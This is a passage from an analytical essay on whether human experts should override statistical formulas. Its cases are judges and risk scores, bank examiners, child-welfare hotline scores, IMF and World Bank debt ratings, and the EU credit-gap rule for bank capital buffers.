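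Pruss blames the way the state introduced the tool. The tool was supposed to prompt judges to order a background report on people with low or high scores, but counties already had their own customs about when to order one. Judges also received poor information about the tool. And after years of public criticism, the commission had removed so much that the final version showed a judge only the words "Additional Information" or "NA". The usual explanation, that people lose trust in a formula after seeing it make mistakes, doesn't fit well, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment criticised this tool.

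Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15. Those 15 were probably more familiar with risk tools than most judges, so others may have used this one even less. A judge who never looks at a score isn't picking out the cases it gets wrong, so we can learn little from their neglect of the tool about how well judges predict.

### Bank examiners and a crude formula

US bank examiners visit a bank, review its loans and meet its managers, then rate it from 1 (soundest) to 5 (in the most serious trouble). Examiners have no official score to overrule, so Agarwal, Morais and colleagues built one in *Noisy Experts?* (2024), using 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Their formula predicts the rating an average examiner would give a bank with the same accounts in the same state and quarter. The researchers treat any gap between that prediction and the actual rating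 as the examiner's discretion.

The examiners knew something that the accounts left out. When they rated a bank more harshly than the formula did, its existing loans tended to get worse over the next quarter. Their ratings also predicted these changes better than the formula did. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, for example, examiners had rated it an unsatisfactory 3 overall because of concerns about its management, although they gave it a fair 2 on everything else.

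This is weaker evidence for experts than it may seem, because Agarwal and colleagues fitted the formula to examiners' past ratings. The formula therefore estimates how examiners would usually rate a bank based on its accounts, which may differ from what the accounts indicate about future losses. A formula fitted to actual losses might have done better, and the researchers deliberately didn't test the examiners against a more advanced model.

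Examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than the others, and they made ratings less consistent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a bank that would otherwise get a rating of 2 has a 4.2 percent chance of getting a 3 or worse because of which examiner it gets. A rating one point harsher leads a bank to raise its capital ratio by about 24 percent of the typical level and to lend less.

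The overall rating combines six component ratings, including management, capital and earnings. Examiners gave management about half the total weight, although it is one of the most subjective. Agarwal and colleagues combined the same six ratings using fixed weights, which reduced the weight on management to 29 percent. This predicted loan problems slightly better than the examiners' overall ratings did, but it was worse at predicting the next year's rating. The second comparison may favour the examiners, because next year's examiner can see this year's rating and may stay close to it. As with the case-file readers in Meehl's book, the examiners' observations seem valuable, but a fixed rule may combine them at least as well.

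### When the score itself is wrong

The best evidence for letting people overrule a formula comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. The highest-risk cases get a "mandatory" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

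For some time after the launch, a fault caused some of the tool's inputs to read zero, so workers unknowingly saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Their data cover 11,802 referrals in which workers were free to decide.

Workers investigated 66 percent of cases with a mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that had the label by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. These decisions seem to have been good, since the county offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were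 too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases in that range.

The workers could notice these mistakes because they had heard the call, could look up the original records, which still showed the correct history, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A person is likely to catch a faulty input only if they have another way to find out what it should have been. In the dam agency, an engineer who has just visited a dam may know that its seepage gauge is broken, but a panel that sees only the gauge readings would make the same mistake as the formula.

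The workers' success doesn't show that they could improve on a working formula. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly judged them by how closely their decisions followed the correct score, so the best they could do by that measure was match it. The workers still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label. Some of these cases probably warranted investigation, since workers investigated about 45 percent of all referrals, but the label may also have influenced their decisions.

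The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was broken. An agency can learn more from overrides by reviewing them together. If workers suddenly start rejecting high scores for families with a certain kind of record, the agency should check how the tool processes that record.

### Which way overrides lean

Outside bail, officials usually override a score to treat someone as a higher risk. In lending, for example, *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined 37,449 ratings that a large US bank gave its business borrowers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated the risk from 1 to 15, and a manager then set the final rating. For loans with a score of 9, the most common score, managers left 7,671 ratings unchanged, raised 3,133 to 10 or 11, and lowered 1,304 to 7 or 8. Managers also differed from one another in how they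 adjusted ratings.

Harding and Vasconcelos didn't test whether these changes made the ratings more accurate, partly because there were only 359 defaults. But models could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95 percent accuracy from information the bank already held, including coded opinions about each borrower's management. So most of the managers' reasoning seems to have relied on recorded information that a scorecard could include.

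The table compares the direction of overrides where the studies report it.

| Setting | Direction of overrides | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | Nearly all towards higher risk | Worse |
| Canadian young offenders | All towards higher risk | Worse |
| Georgia parole, borderline scores | 1,254 to closer supervision, 941 to looser | Not measured |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | 12% of release advice, 54% of detention advice | Worse for about 90% of judges |
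| Business loans scored 9 | 3,133 to higher risk, 1,304 to lower | Not measured |

Researchers have not shown in any of these settings that officials, on average, predict better than a working formula with a validated record, though the bail study suggests that a minority can. Excessive caution doesn't seem to be the only problem, because accuracy can also fall when officials lean towards leniency. In another Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues review, Guay and Parent looked at 237 overrides among 3,646 people. Staff had lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and the new levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

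Fear of blame probably explains much of the caution. A probation officer who leaves someone at a low risk level may be blamed if that person commits a violent crime, but few people will ask why a harmless person had to report every week. The bank in Harding and Vasconcelos's study judged its rating managers by how much risk they let it take, and had other staff look for new business.

Bail decisions provide some evidence of how real officials respond to the prospect of blame, which the earlier experiments lacked. Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a formula's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if the formula had agreed with them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang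 (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges are unlikely to have known more about defendants after the election than before it, so at least some of their overrides probably depended on how much criticism they expected.

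## What happens when the IMF and World Bank overrule their debt formula?

According to Henning's *Getting Debt Sustainability Analysis Right* (2026), IMF and World Bank staff adjust their debt formula's signal in about 20 percent of low-income country cases. Between 2006 and 2015, these overrides tended to favour countries politically aligned with the institutions' major shareholders. In 2026, staff reported that judgment had generally helped with unusual countries but had also added false alarms. Both findings may be true, because the rules that let staff correct a misleading signal also let them favour politically aligned countries.

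### From forecast to rating

Staff first score a country's debt-carrying capacity, meaning how much debt it can bear before trouble becomes likely. The World Bank's ratings of the country's policies and institutions make up 45 percent of the score. Economic growth counts for 20 percent, foreign reserves for 15, and money sent home by workers abroad and world growth for 10 each. The score puts the country in a weak, medium or strong group.

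Staff then forecast five measures of debt over ten years and compare them with the thresholds for the country's group. The IMF and World Bank's *Review of Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries*, a presentation for the 2026 public consultation, gives the current thresholds in percent:

| Debt measure | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of external debt / GDP | 30 | 40 | 55 |
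| Present value of external debt / exports | 140 | 180 | 240 |
| External debt payments / exports | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| External debt payments / government revenue | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Present value of all public debt / GDP | 35 | 55 | 70 |

Present value is what future payments are worth today, so low-interest loans count for less than their face value. An interest-free loan of $100 million repaid in a single payment after 20 years has a present value of about $38 million at the institutions' discount rate of 5 percent.

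Staff repeat the forecasts under stress tests, which include slower growth, weaker exports, a fall in the currency and several shocks at once. They also test some countries for particular dangers, such as natural disasters. A breach of a threshold generally counts only if it occurs in more than one year.

The threshold for a weak-capacity country's external debt is a present value of 30 percent of GDP. Suppose such a country's debt peaks at 28 percent in the baseline forecast but stays at 33 percent for several years under a stress test. If no other measure crosses its threshold in the baseline, the formula gives a moderate-risk signal. If the baseline rose to 31 percent for several years, the signal would become high risk. If the country instead moved up to medium capacity, its threshold would be 40 percent, and neither of the original external debt forecasts would breach it.

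The four measures of external debt determine the main signal, and the measure of all public debt contributes to a supplementary one. Staff then decide whether to override the signal. The final rating is low risk, moderate risk, high risk or "in debt distress".

Staff separately judge whether the debt is sustainable. They call it unsustainable when no politically and economically feasible policies have a reasonable chance of avoiding a restructuring, in which creditors agree to be paid less or later.

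### What depends on the rating

The International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, gives grants instead of loans to many countries at high risk of external debt distress. The African Development Bank also links its lending policies to the ratings. According to a joint brief by debt justice organisations, *Improving the IMF and World Bank's Debt Sustainability Framework for Low-Income Countries* (2025), the assessments also affect how private creditors judge a country's risk. In a restructuring, the assessments help determine how much creditors must give up, which can be billions of dollars.

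A government has reasons to want either a high-risk or a moderate-risk rating. A high rating can bring grants, but it can also deter commercial lenders. A moderate rating reassures them, but more of the country's aid may come as loans. In their June 2026 review, IMF and World Bank staff worry that some lenders rely mechanically on the ratings. Those lenders can end up applying a fixed rule to a rating that staff reached by judgment.

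The institutions also have their own interests. The World Bank is often a poor country's largest single creditor. The IMF faces pressure from its members to lend to governments that may be unable to repay, and Henning describes the debt assessments as a defence against that pressure. That defence is weaker if staff can change the assessments under enough pressure.

### Whom the overrides favoured

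The debt framework is unusually well suited to studying political influence because its rules show what rating a country would have received without an override. In *Room for discretion?*, Lang and Presbitero (2018) used internal data on every assessment of a low-income country between December 2006 and January 2015. They identified where the official rating differed from the rating the rules implied, then examined which countries benefited.

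Countries politically aligned with the institutions' major shareholders were more likely to get a rating better than the rules implied. The effect was stronger in election years and in borderline cases.

Staff should use judgment more often when a country is just above a threshold, because a small piece of extra information can reasonably change its rating. That would explain the borderline result without political influence, but not why the changes favoured allies. Powerful countries may be more likely to rescue a friendly government, which would make its debts safer than the formula suggests. But the rescues would also have to become more likely in election years to explain the whole pattern, so political influence seems the simpler explanation.

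Ratings can be influenced without an instruction from a shareholder. Lang (2024) argues in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* that staff have ideological biases that affect their work. Staff may also soften a harsh rating for a shareholder's ally in advance because they expect the Board to question it.

These results show bias in which countries received overrides, but not that the overrides made the ratings less accurate. Suppose staff lower the ratings of ten allies from high to moderate risk and only one falls into distress. The staff may have acted for political reasons and still been right about the other nine, since most high-risk countries avoid distress anyway. To measure the effect on accuracy, researchers would need to compare the allies' outcomes with those of similar countries whose ratings staff left alone.

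The study also covers an older version of the framework. The 2017 review gave staff more detailed guidance on judgment, partly so they would treat countries more evenly, and the revised framework took effect in 2018. Political alignment may therefore matter less now than it did in Lang and Presbitero's data.

### Judgment before the formula runs

Staff can also influence a rating without overriding the formula. World Bank staff score each country's policies and institutions from 1 to 6 on 16 criteria, from debt management to gender equality. Those scores help determine the country's debt-carrying capacity, which sets its debt thresholds. The weights are fixed, but a generous score can lift a country into a higher-capacity group with higher thresholds. Henning would keep only the criteria that plausibly affect a country's ability to pay its debts.

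Forecasts give staff more room for judgment. Henning cites a 2024 study by Gaudin, Harnoys-Vannier and Kessler, who found that five-year forecasts of low-income countries' total debt were too low by more than 10 percent of GDP on average. They blame slow reforms, overly optimistic growth expectations and neglect of country-specific conditions. In the worked example, an error half that size in the external debt forecast could hide a breach by making a baseline of 33 percent look like 28 percent.

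When a country is already restructuring its debt, the forecasts may instead be too pessimistic. Henning also cites Virketis, who found that forecasts in these cases were far too pessimistic about GDP and exchange rates. Virketis wrote the paper at an investment firm, and investors lose more when a pessimistic forecast leads to more debt relief. The finding is still plausible, because a pessimistic forecast makes it less likely that the country will need a second restructuring soon after the first.

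Staff also have some discretion over which formula applies, and few overrides of a single risk rating could matter as much as that choice. The IMF uses a different framework for richer countries that borrow mainly from markets, and countries near the boundary can fall on either side. Henning estimates that Ghana's creditors might have had to give only half as much debt relief if the IMF had assessed Ghana under that framework.

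Lang and Presbitero's comparison can't detect any of this because it starts from the formula's rating. If a friendly government gets an overly optimistic forecast, the formula itself produces the better rating, and no override appears in the data.

### What the staff found in 2026

The 2026 review is more favourable to judgment. IMF and World Bank staff found that judgment had generally improved outcomes for countries that differ from the typical low-income country. We would expect experts to help most here, because the framework has only three sets of thresholds for about 75 countries. A small island with large reserves may have little in common with a landlocked country recovering from war.

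The same staff found that using judgment to reflect long-term risks had added false positives. Suppose a country's oil will run out in ten years. Staff can warn about this by raising the rating to high risk today, but the rating doesn't show that the danger is a decade away. If nothing happens within two years, the warning counts as a false alarm. Some of these mistakes may therefore come from how the framework reports risk rather than from poor judgment. The staff propose to show separately how severe a high-risk country's problems are over the next two years, in years three to five, and after that.

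The staff were assessing their own institutions' work, and their June note gives no figures for either finding. The findings would be more convincing if the staff published the formula's rating, the final rating and the later outcome for every country since 2018.

Even those data might not settle the matter. Gill and Pinto write in *Making the Low-Income Country Debt Sustainability Framework Fit for Purpose* that the framework covers about 75 countries. If staff assessed each one every year and overrode the formula 20 percent of the time, they would make 15 overrides a year, or 120 in eight years. If about a third of countries are at high risk, 5 percent of those fall into distress within two years, and no others do, the rate for all countries is about 1.7 percent. At that rate, we would expect only about two of the 120 overrides to precede a new case of distress, far too few to show whether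 staff or the formula predicts better.

### How IMF programmes complicate the record

Distress has followed only about 5 percent of high-risk ratings within two years, but even useful warnings of a rare event are usually false alarms. On the rough figures above, a country rated high-risk is about three times as likely to fall into distress as the average country.

The review's other headline result is that every new case of distress since 2018 followed a high-risk rating. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because staff also assign the "in debt distress" rating that the test uses as its outcome. The test therefore compares one staff rating with another, and a country whose finances are getting worse may naturally be rated high risk before it is rated in distress. A more independent test would use events that outsiders can verify, such as missed payments.

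The 5 percent figure is hard to interpret because IMF programmes, which combine loans with economic reforms, may prevent the distress that the ratings predict. Of the 16 high-risk countries with problems in the next five years, 15 had such programmes.

Programmes can also delay distress without preventing it. A government may use new loans to pay old debts for three years and then need a restructuring anyway, but the two-year test would count the original warning as false. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, warns in *What Policy-Makers Should Watch for in the Review of the Low-Income Country* (2026) that better analysis alone won't solve debt crises if creditors and governments still have incentives to delay restructurings.

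Only one of the 16 countries lacked a programme, so we can't use it to estimate how the other 15 would have fared without one. A longer test period would include more of the delayed crises, but it would also give programmes more time to prevent crises that would otherwise have happened. We therefore can't conclude from the 5 percent figure that 95 percent of the warnings were mistaken, or from the programmes that most of the warnings were right.

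Formulas without staff judgment also make many mistakes. Von Luckner, Horn and two colleagues at the World Bank tested a very large number of models in 2024. According to Henning, even the best missed about a third of distress cases and raised false alarms in about a third of cases without distress. The final ratings since 2018 have a similar rate of false alarms and no missed cases. This is weak evidence that judgment helps, because there have been few new cases since then and the two sets of results may define distress differently.

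The same researchers found that a model with three variables predicted distress about as well as the current framework. The variables are the strength of a country's institutions, its reserves relative to imports, and its external debt payments relative to exports. The IMF and World Bank could probably simplify the formula without losing accuracy, which would make it easier for outsiders to see where judgment had changed a rating.

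### A formula for unsustainable debt

Staff have the most freedom when they judge whether debt is sustainable. They look at how large and persistent the breaches of the thresholds are, but there is no rule for when to call debt unsustainable. This freedom can be dangerous. In 2016, Ghana's debt was growing explosively, but staff still didn't call it unsustainable. New oil discoveries and a revision of the GDP statistics made the country's position look better. The revision cut the reported debt ratio by 20 percent in a year.

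In 2021, staff rated Ghana at high risk but judged its debt sustainable, provided the government carried out its plan to reduce the deficit. Within a year, the government accepted that it needed a comprehensive restructuring. Staff made a similar judgment about Kenya in 2021, relying on promised tax and spending reforms. Protests against the tax measures disrupted that programme in 2024 and left Kenya in a precarious position, but they did not prove that its debt was unsustainable.

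Critics disagree about which way these judgments are biased. Chinese officials often argue that the institutions call debt unsustainable too quickly and should give countries more time to grow. The economists Guzmán and Stiglitz argue that the assessments contribute to debt relief that is too small and too late. Parties that distrust the judgments for opposite reasons may all prefer a rule that none of them controls, as Porter's account of quantification would predict. In their presentation, the IMF and World Bank similarly argue for reform because the lack of a clear framework could prevent creditors from agreeing on a restructuring.

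The staff therefore propose a mechanical signal for unsustainable debt that would apply only to countries whose final rating is high risk or in distress. Three statistical models, each using a different measure of the country's debt along with its debt-carrying capacity, would estimate the probability that the debt is unsustainable. The signal would be "unsustainable" if any of the three probabilities reached a fixed cutoff.

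Suppose each model had a cutoff of 40 percent and the models gave 25, 31 and 44 percent. The third model alone would make the signal "unsustainable", even though the average is 33 percent. A rule like this catches more cases than any single model but also raises more false alarms. If each model wrongly flagged 5 percent of countries and their errors were independent, the combined rule would wrongly flag about 14 percent. The real models share data, so their errors would overlap and the total would be lower.

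The staff want this signal to raise fewer false alarms than the signals for debt stress. If lenders read that a country's debt is unsustainable, they may refuse to lend, and the country may then need a restructuring it could have avoided. A higher cutoff reduces false alarms, but it also makes the formula miss more countries that do need a restructuring.

The proposal would move the framework towards formulas, though staff would still have the last word:

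| Question | Current framework | Staff proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is the external debt? | Formula, then judgment | Updated formula, then judgment |
| How risky is all public debt? | External formula plus one benchmark, then judgment | Separate formula with three measures, then judgment |
| Is the debt sustainable? | Judgment alone | Formula, then judgment |
| Are there domestic or long-term problems? | Mainly judgment | New tools to inform judgment |

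Both Boards have approved the reforms. According to an opinion column on allAfrica (2026), the IMF's Board considered them on 9 September 2026 and the World Bank's approved them on 15 September. Reuters' *IMF, World Bank move to strengthen debt rules for low-income nations* (2026) mentions "new tools to assess debt sustainability", which fits the proposed signal but doesn't name it. The institutions expect to start using the revised framework in the second half of 2027, so it has no track record yet.

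Gill and Pinto wanted to go further and replace the framework. They argue that its designers assumed poor countries owed almost all their public debt to official foreign lenders on cheap terms. Many now borrow at home or from private investors. If this change has made the formula less accurate, staff may have had good grounds for some overrides. But updating the formula helps every country, whether or not staff notice the problem in each case.

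### Separating economics from politics

The case for keeping some discretion is strong. Formulas miss many crises, countries differ greatly, and a government's willingness to pay can depend on events that no model includes. If a cyclone has just destroyed a country's main export crop, staff should not wait for next year's data. Henning thinks judgment can't realistically be eliminated and expects more complicated debts to create more factors that models leave out. But the bias Lang and Presbitero found is a reason to limit when staff can overrule the formula and to make them explain what it missed.

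Henning is mainly concerned that political judgments often enter the analysis as economic assumptions. A forecast that debt will fall may depend on parliament passing an unpopular tax, but readers see only the projected line on a chart. He wants staff to keep the economic analysis separate from political judgments and to state how likely the government is to carry out its plans.

Suppose a country's debt has an 80 percent chance of being sustainable if the government raises taxes as promised, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If staff think there is a 40 percent chance of the tax rise, the overall chance is

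0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%.

A statement that the debt is "sustainable provided the government implements its plan" omits the most important number, the 40 percent. If staff published it, outsiders could challenge it, and the institutions could later check whether the economists or the political analysts had made the mistake.

Henning also wants to separate the staff's analysis from the Boards' decisions. A Board may have strategic reasons to lend to a country that probably can't repay. He thinks the Board should openly take responsibility for that decision and not press staff to change the forecast, and that staff should not adjust their analysis to justify the loan. For the largest loans, he suggests that rival teams argue the optimistic and pessimistic cases before senior managers.

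The main obstacle is that the IMF tries to stay out of its members' domestic politics. Its staff already analyse whether governments can deliver reforms, but they keep much of that analysis out of public documents to avoid accusations of taking sides. Henning argues that assessing a government's prospects isn't interference. Publishing a low estimate could still scare lenders or encourage opponents of the reform. The institutions could reduce this risk by recording the estimates at the time and publishing them a few years later.

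## Why do European authorities not follow the credit-gap rule for bank capital?

European authorities don't follow the credit-gap rule because it is only advisory under EU law and has produced a buffer of zero for most countries most of the time. A growing number of authorities prefer to require some extra capital even in normal times. The rule has never set a buffer by itself, whereas the IMF and World Bank's debt formula sets a rating unless staff override it. The best-known estimate of the rule's benefits, that it would have covered the cost of Europe's bank rescues after 2008, appears to rest on a currency error.

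### From credit gap to buffer

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra capital requirement that authorities can raise when lending booms and remove when trouble comes, so that banks can take losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank regulators, set out the formula for the buffer in *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), written in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

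The formula starts with the debts of households and firms as a percentage of GDP, then subtracts the long-run trend of that ratio. The difference is the credit gap. If y(t) is the ratio in quarter t and g(t) is the trend, the trend is the line that minimises

sum of [y(t) − g(t)]² + λ × sum of [(g(t) − g(t−1)) − (g(t−1) − g(t−2))]².

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. The Basel method sets λ at 400,000, which penalizes bending so heavily that the trend changes direction very slowly. Each quarter's trend uses only the data up to that quarter.

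The gap x, in percentage points, then determines the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones:

- below a gap of 2, the buffer is 0
- from 2 to 10, it is 0.3125x − 0.625
- above 10, it is 2.5.

If credit is 126 percent of GDP and its trend is 120 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 0.3125 × 6 − 0.625 = 1.25 percent. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital.

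### How well the gap predicts crises

Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared several indicators and found that the credit gap was the best guide to when banks should build up a capital buffer. It was less useful for deciding when to release the buffer. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, were a better guide for that decision because they react as soon as banks are in distress.

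Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, calculated the rates the formula would have given before the 2007–2008 crisis. At the end of 2006, it would have given the maximum of 2.5 percent for the United States, Ireland, Spain, Greece, Portugal and Italy, and 1.84 percent for the United Kingdom. But it would have given zero for Belgium and the Netherlands, and Germany is not among the countries with a positive rate at any time from 2004 to 2006. Support for banks later added heavily to government debt in all three countries (Eurostat, 2018).

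Döme and Sigmund report that the crisis hit hard in almost all the countries where the rule would have set a positive rate in 2005 and 2006. Their test is generous, since a country counts as hit if any one of several databases records a crisis there, and Australia and India both qualify. The Basel Committee wrote the formula after the crisis, so 2008 isn't an independent test of it.

Critics have found several faults in the credit gap. Its trend depends on where a country's data begin, especially when the series is short. A formerly communist country may start with very little bank lending, so the gap can signal a dangerous boom when lending is only catching up. Geršl and Seidler (2011) found such false signals in several Central and Eastern European countries.

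Years of rapid lending also pull the trend upwards, and it stays high after lending has collapsed, so the gap can remain negative long into the next upswing. Austria's credit ratio was 139.1 percent of GDP in September 2025, 16.6 points below trend, according to FMA's *Details about the Countercyclical Capital Buffer (CCyB)*. If the trend did not change, the ratio would have to rise by 18.6 points before the formula produced a buffer above zero.

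Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the US credit gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revisions came about because the estimated trend changed as data for later years were added, and few came from corrections to the original data.

A fall in GDP can also widen the gap. If credit is 150 percent of GDP and exactly on trend, a 5 percent fall in GDP raises the ratio to about 158 percent, even though credit has not grown. With the trend unchanged, the formula would give a buffer of over 1.8 percent in the middle of a recession. Repullo and Saurina (2011) criticised the gap because it tends to move in the opposite direction to economic growth.

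Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The Credit-to-GDP gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, accept many of the criticisms as accurate but think some overlook the buffer's purpose, which is to protect banks from the aftermath of excessive lending rather than to smooth the business cycle. They therefore consider its correlation with growth the wrong test, and they note that this correlation is weaker outside the periods when the buffer would be switched off. Across many countries and crises, they find the gap to be a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness.

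Their other reply is that supervisors should consider the gap but need not follow it. This answers the critics, but if supervisors may set the gap aside whenever they doubt it, its good record on past crises is weak evidence of how well their decisions will turn out.

Replacing the gap with something better has proved difficult. The economist James Hamilton proposed another way to calculate the trend. But Drehmann and Yetman tested this and other remedies in 2018 and found that they had problems of their own, according to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*.

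### Guided discretion

EU law adopted the formula as an aid to judgment. Article 136 of *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires each country's authority to calculate a "buffer guide" every quarter, based on the credit gap, as a reference for its "exercise of judgment". The authority must also consider any other variables it thinks relevant and the recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Regulators call this arrangement "guided discretion".

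The authority normally chooses a rate between 0 and 2.5 percent, in steps of 0.25 percentage points, and can set a higher rate if it justifies it. Every quarter it must publish the gap, the guide, its chosen rate and its reasons. Banks usually get 12 months to meet an increase.

Döme and Sigmund examined the rates that authorities in the EU, Norway and Iceland announced between 2015 and 2023. If authorities followed the guide, a one-point rise in it would raise the actual rate by about one point. The estimated effect was −0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. The credit gap and the credit ratio together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in rates. *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?* (Herz and Keller, 2023) also found that the gap was not crucial to the decisions, and calls this a "puzzle".

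The guide was zero in at least three-quarters of the observations, so these estimates depend on the few countries and years in which it was positive. Much of the disagreement also came from authorities that required a buffer when the guide was zero.

Döme and Sigmund go a little too far in concluding that authorities didn't follow the ESRB's recommended indicators either, such as loan growth and house prices. Household loan growth had a statistically significant link with higher buffer rates in three of their six models. Those three also compare countries with one another, whereas the other three look only at changes within each country. So countries where household lending grew faster tended to have higher buffers, but there is little sign that authorities raised the rate when lending in their own country sped up. Herz and Keller, who studied only countries that had used the buffer, found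 that house price growth and the share of bad loans mattered.

Two other factors were more closely related to the rates. Authorities with a policy of keeping a positive buffer in normal times set rates about one percentage point higher than the others. This is partly true by definition, since an authority with such a policy will usually set a positive rate.

The other factor was who pays for bank supervision. Rates were about 0.4 points higher where banks contributed nothing, and Döme and Sigmund suggest that banks may gain influence over supervisors they fund. But banks contributed nothing in only seven countries, and two of these, Sweden and the Czech Republic, had the normal-times policy throughout. When Döme and Sigmund excluded countries with that policy, the difference fell to 0.06 points and was no longer significant. Bank funding may discourage authorities from adopting the policy,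 but the result could also reflect something else about Sweden and the Czech Republic.

### Would the rule have paid for the bank rescues?

Döme and Sigmund estimate that the credit-gap rule would have made EU banks build up about €287 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006. Supporting financial institutions cost EU governments about €240 billion between 2007 and 2017, so the extra capital would apparently have been enough to cover that cost.

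The total appears to be far too high because the calculation treats amounts in several national currencies as euros. Hungary alone accounts for €182 billion, eight times as much as Spain. The calculation gives Hungarian banks €11,299 billion of loans to the private sector. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Consolidated balance sheet of MFIs* (2007) shows loans to firms and households of 11,223 billion forints at the time, when a euro was worth about 252 forints. The Danish, Swedish and Czech figures seem to have the same problem. The table converts all four currencies at the end-of-2006 rates in the Finnish Tax Administration's *Valuuttakurssit* (2006).

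| Country | Extra capital as published (€ billion) | After conversion (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 182.2 | 0.7 |
| Denmark | 25.8 | 3.5 |
| Sweden | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Czech Republic | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Seven euro-area countries | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Total | 287.5 | 61.5 |

The corrected total is about a quarter of the €240 billion.

Some omissions instead make the sum too low. It leaves out the United Kingdom, although the cost figure includes British rescues. To close the gap between the sum and the cost, British banks would have needed about €9.7 trillion of risk-weighted assets, more than ten times the figure for Spain, which is implausible. Döme and Sigmund also estimate risk-weighted assets from loans to households and firms alone, so their estimates are probably too low. But even doubling the corrected total would give only €123 billion.

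Other assumptions make the estimate too high, and Döme and Sigmund describe it as an upper bound. They assume banks would have raised new capital to meet the whole buffer. But a bank that must hold 8 percent and already holds 10 percent could meet an extra requirement of 2.5 percent by raising only 0.5. A higher requirement might also have slowed lending during the boom, which would have reduced the later buffers, though it might have reduced the losses as well.

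Adding up capital across countries is also a problem, because a Spanish bank's buffer can't absorb a German bank's losses. Irish banks would have had the maximum buffer, worth €4.7 billion, but at the end of 2017 the Irish government's debt from supporting banks was still many times that amount, at 23.3 percent of GDP.

The €240 billion also differs from the amount of capital that banks needed during the crisis, because Eurostat subtracts what governments earned from the rescues, such as fees and dividends, and doesn't count every purchase of bank shares as a cost. In 2014, EU governments still held €166 billion of shares and fund units from the rescues. A buffer equal to the final cost might therefore have been too small to keep the banks open in 2008.

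The rule would probably have helped in countries like Spain and Ireland, where it would have set the buffer at its maximum well before the crisis, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have made the bank rescues unnecessary.

### A buffer in normal times

The pandemic exposed a limit of any rule based on credit, because no measure of lending could have predicted the virus. In March 2020, almost every European authority with a buffer cut or removed it, but many had little or nothing to release. Most credit gaps had been negative since 2015, so following the formula strictly would not have helped them.

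A growing number of authorities have since adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks must hold even when there is no sign of excessive lending. Döme and Sigmund counted nine countries that had this policy by the end of 2023, including Norway, Ireland and the Netherlands. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Positive neutral approach to setting countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) requirements* (2025) describes it as increasingly common in Europe.

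Early action also helps because an increase takes effect only after a delay. Germany announced a buffer of 0.25 percent in 2019 but cancelled it in March 2020, before banks had to comply. The Danish Systemic Risk Council's *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer* adds that banks can meet a gradual increase from their profits, but a sudden one could force them to sell new shares.

The credit-gap formula was never binding, so this isn't strictly a shift from a rule to judgment. It is closer to adopting a different simple rule. An authority that always requires a 1 percent buffer in normal times doesn't have to predict anything, and outsiders can easily check whether it has kept to its policy. It still uses judgment to choose the normal rate and to decide when to go higher or release the buffer.

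A constant buffer is a reasonable response to a noisy signal, but it does not justify ignoring the signal entirely. The table shows how much capital the authority could release under three policies when a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets faces two shocks, a collapse after a lending boom and a pandemic in a quiet year.

| Policy | Collapse after a boom | Pandemic in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
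| Basel formula alone | €2.5 billion | 0 |
| Constant 1 percent | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| At least 1 percent, more if the formula gives more | €2.5 billion | €1 billion |

The third policy protects the bank best in both cases, but it requires the bank to hold at least €1 billion at all times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the extra capital costs borrowers, which economists disagree about. Döme and Sigmund call for more research on the costs and benefits, so authorities have adopted the policy because the argument for it is plausible, although it doesn't yet have much of a track record.

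### Are authorities biased towards doing nothing?

Officials have good reason to delay raising a buffer, because banks will complain at once, while the benefit may come years later or go unnoticed. If this led authorities to do too little, we would expect them to set buffer rates below the formula's.

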